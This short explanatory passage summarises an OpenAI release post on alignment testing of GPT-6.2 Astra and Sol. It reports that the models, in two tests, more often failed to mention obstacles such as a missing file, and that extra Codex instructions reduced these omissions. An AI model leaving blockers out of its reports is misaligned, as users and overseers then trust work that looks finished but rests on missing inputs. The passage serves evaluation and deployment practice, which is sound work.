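OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Developers choose which tests to publish, but OpenAI had little reason to invent a result that makes its new models look worse.

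Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Like the results with stricter prompts in ImpossibleBench, this suggests that the models could often report the problem but did not do so by default. Anyone who runs the same models in another harness may need to add similar instructions. Otherwise, a report could look finished but rely on a file the model never found.
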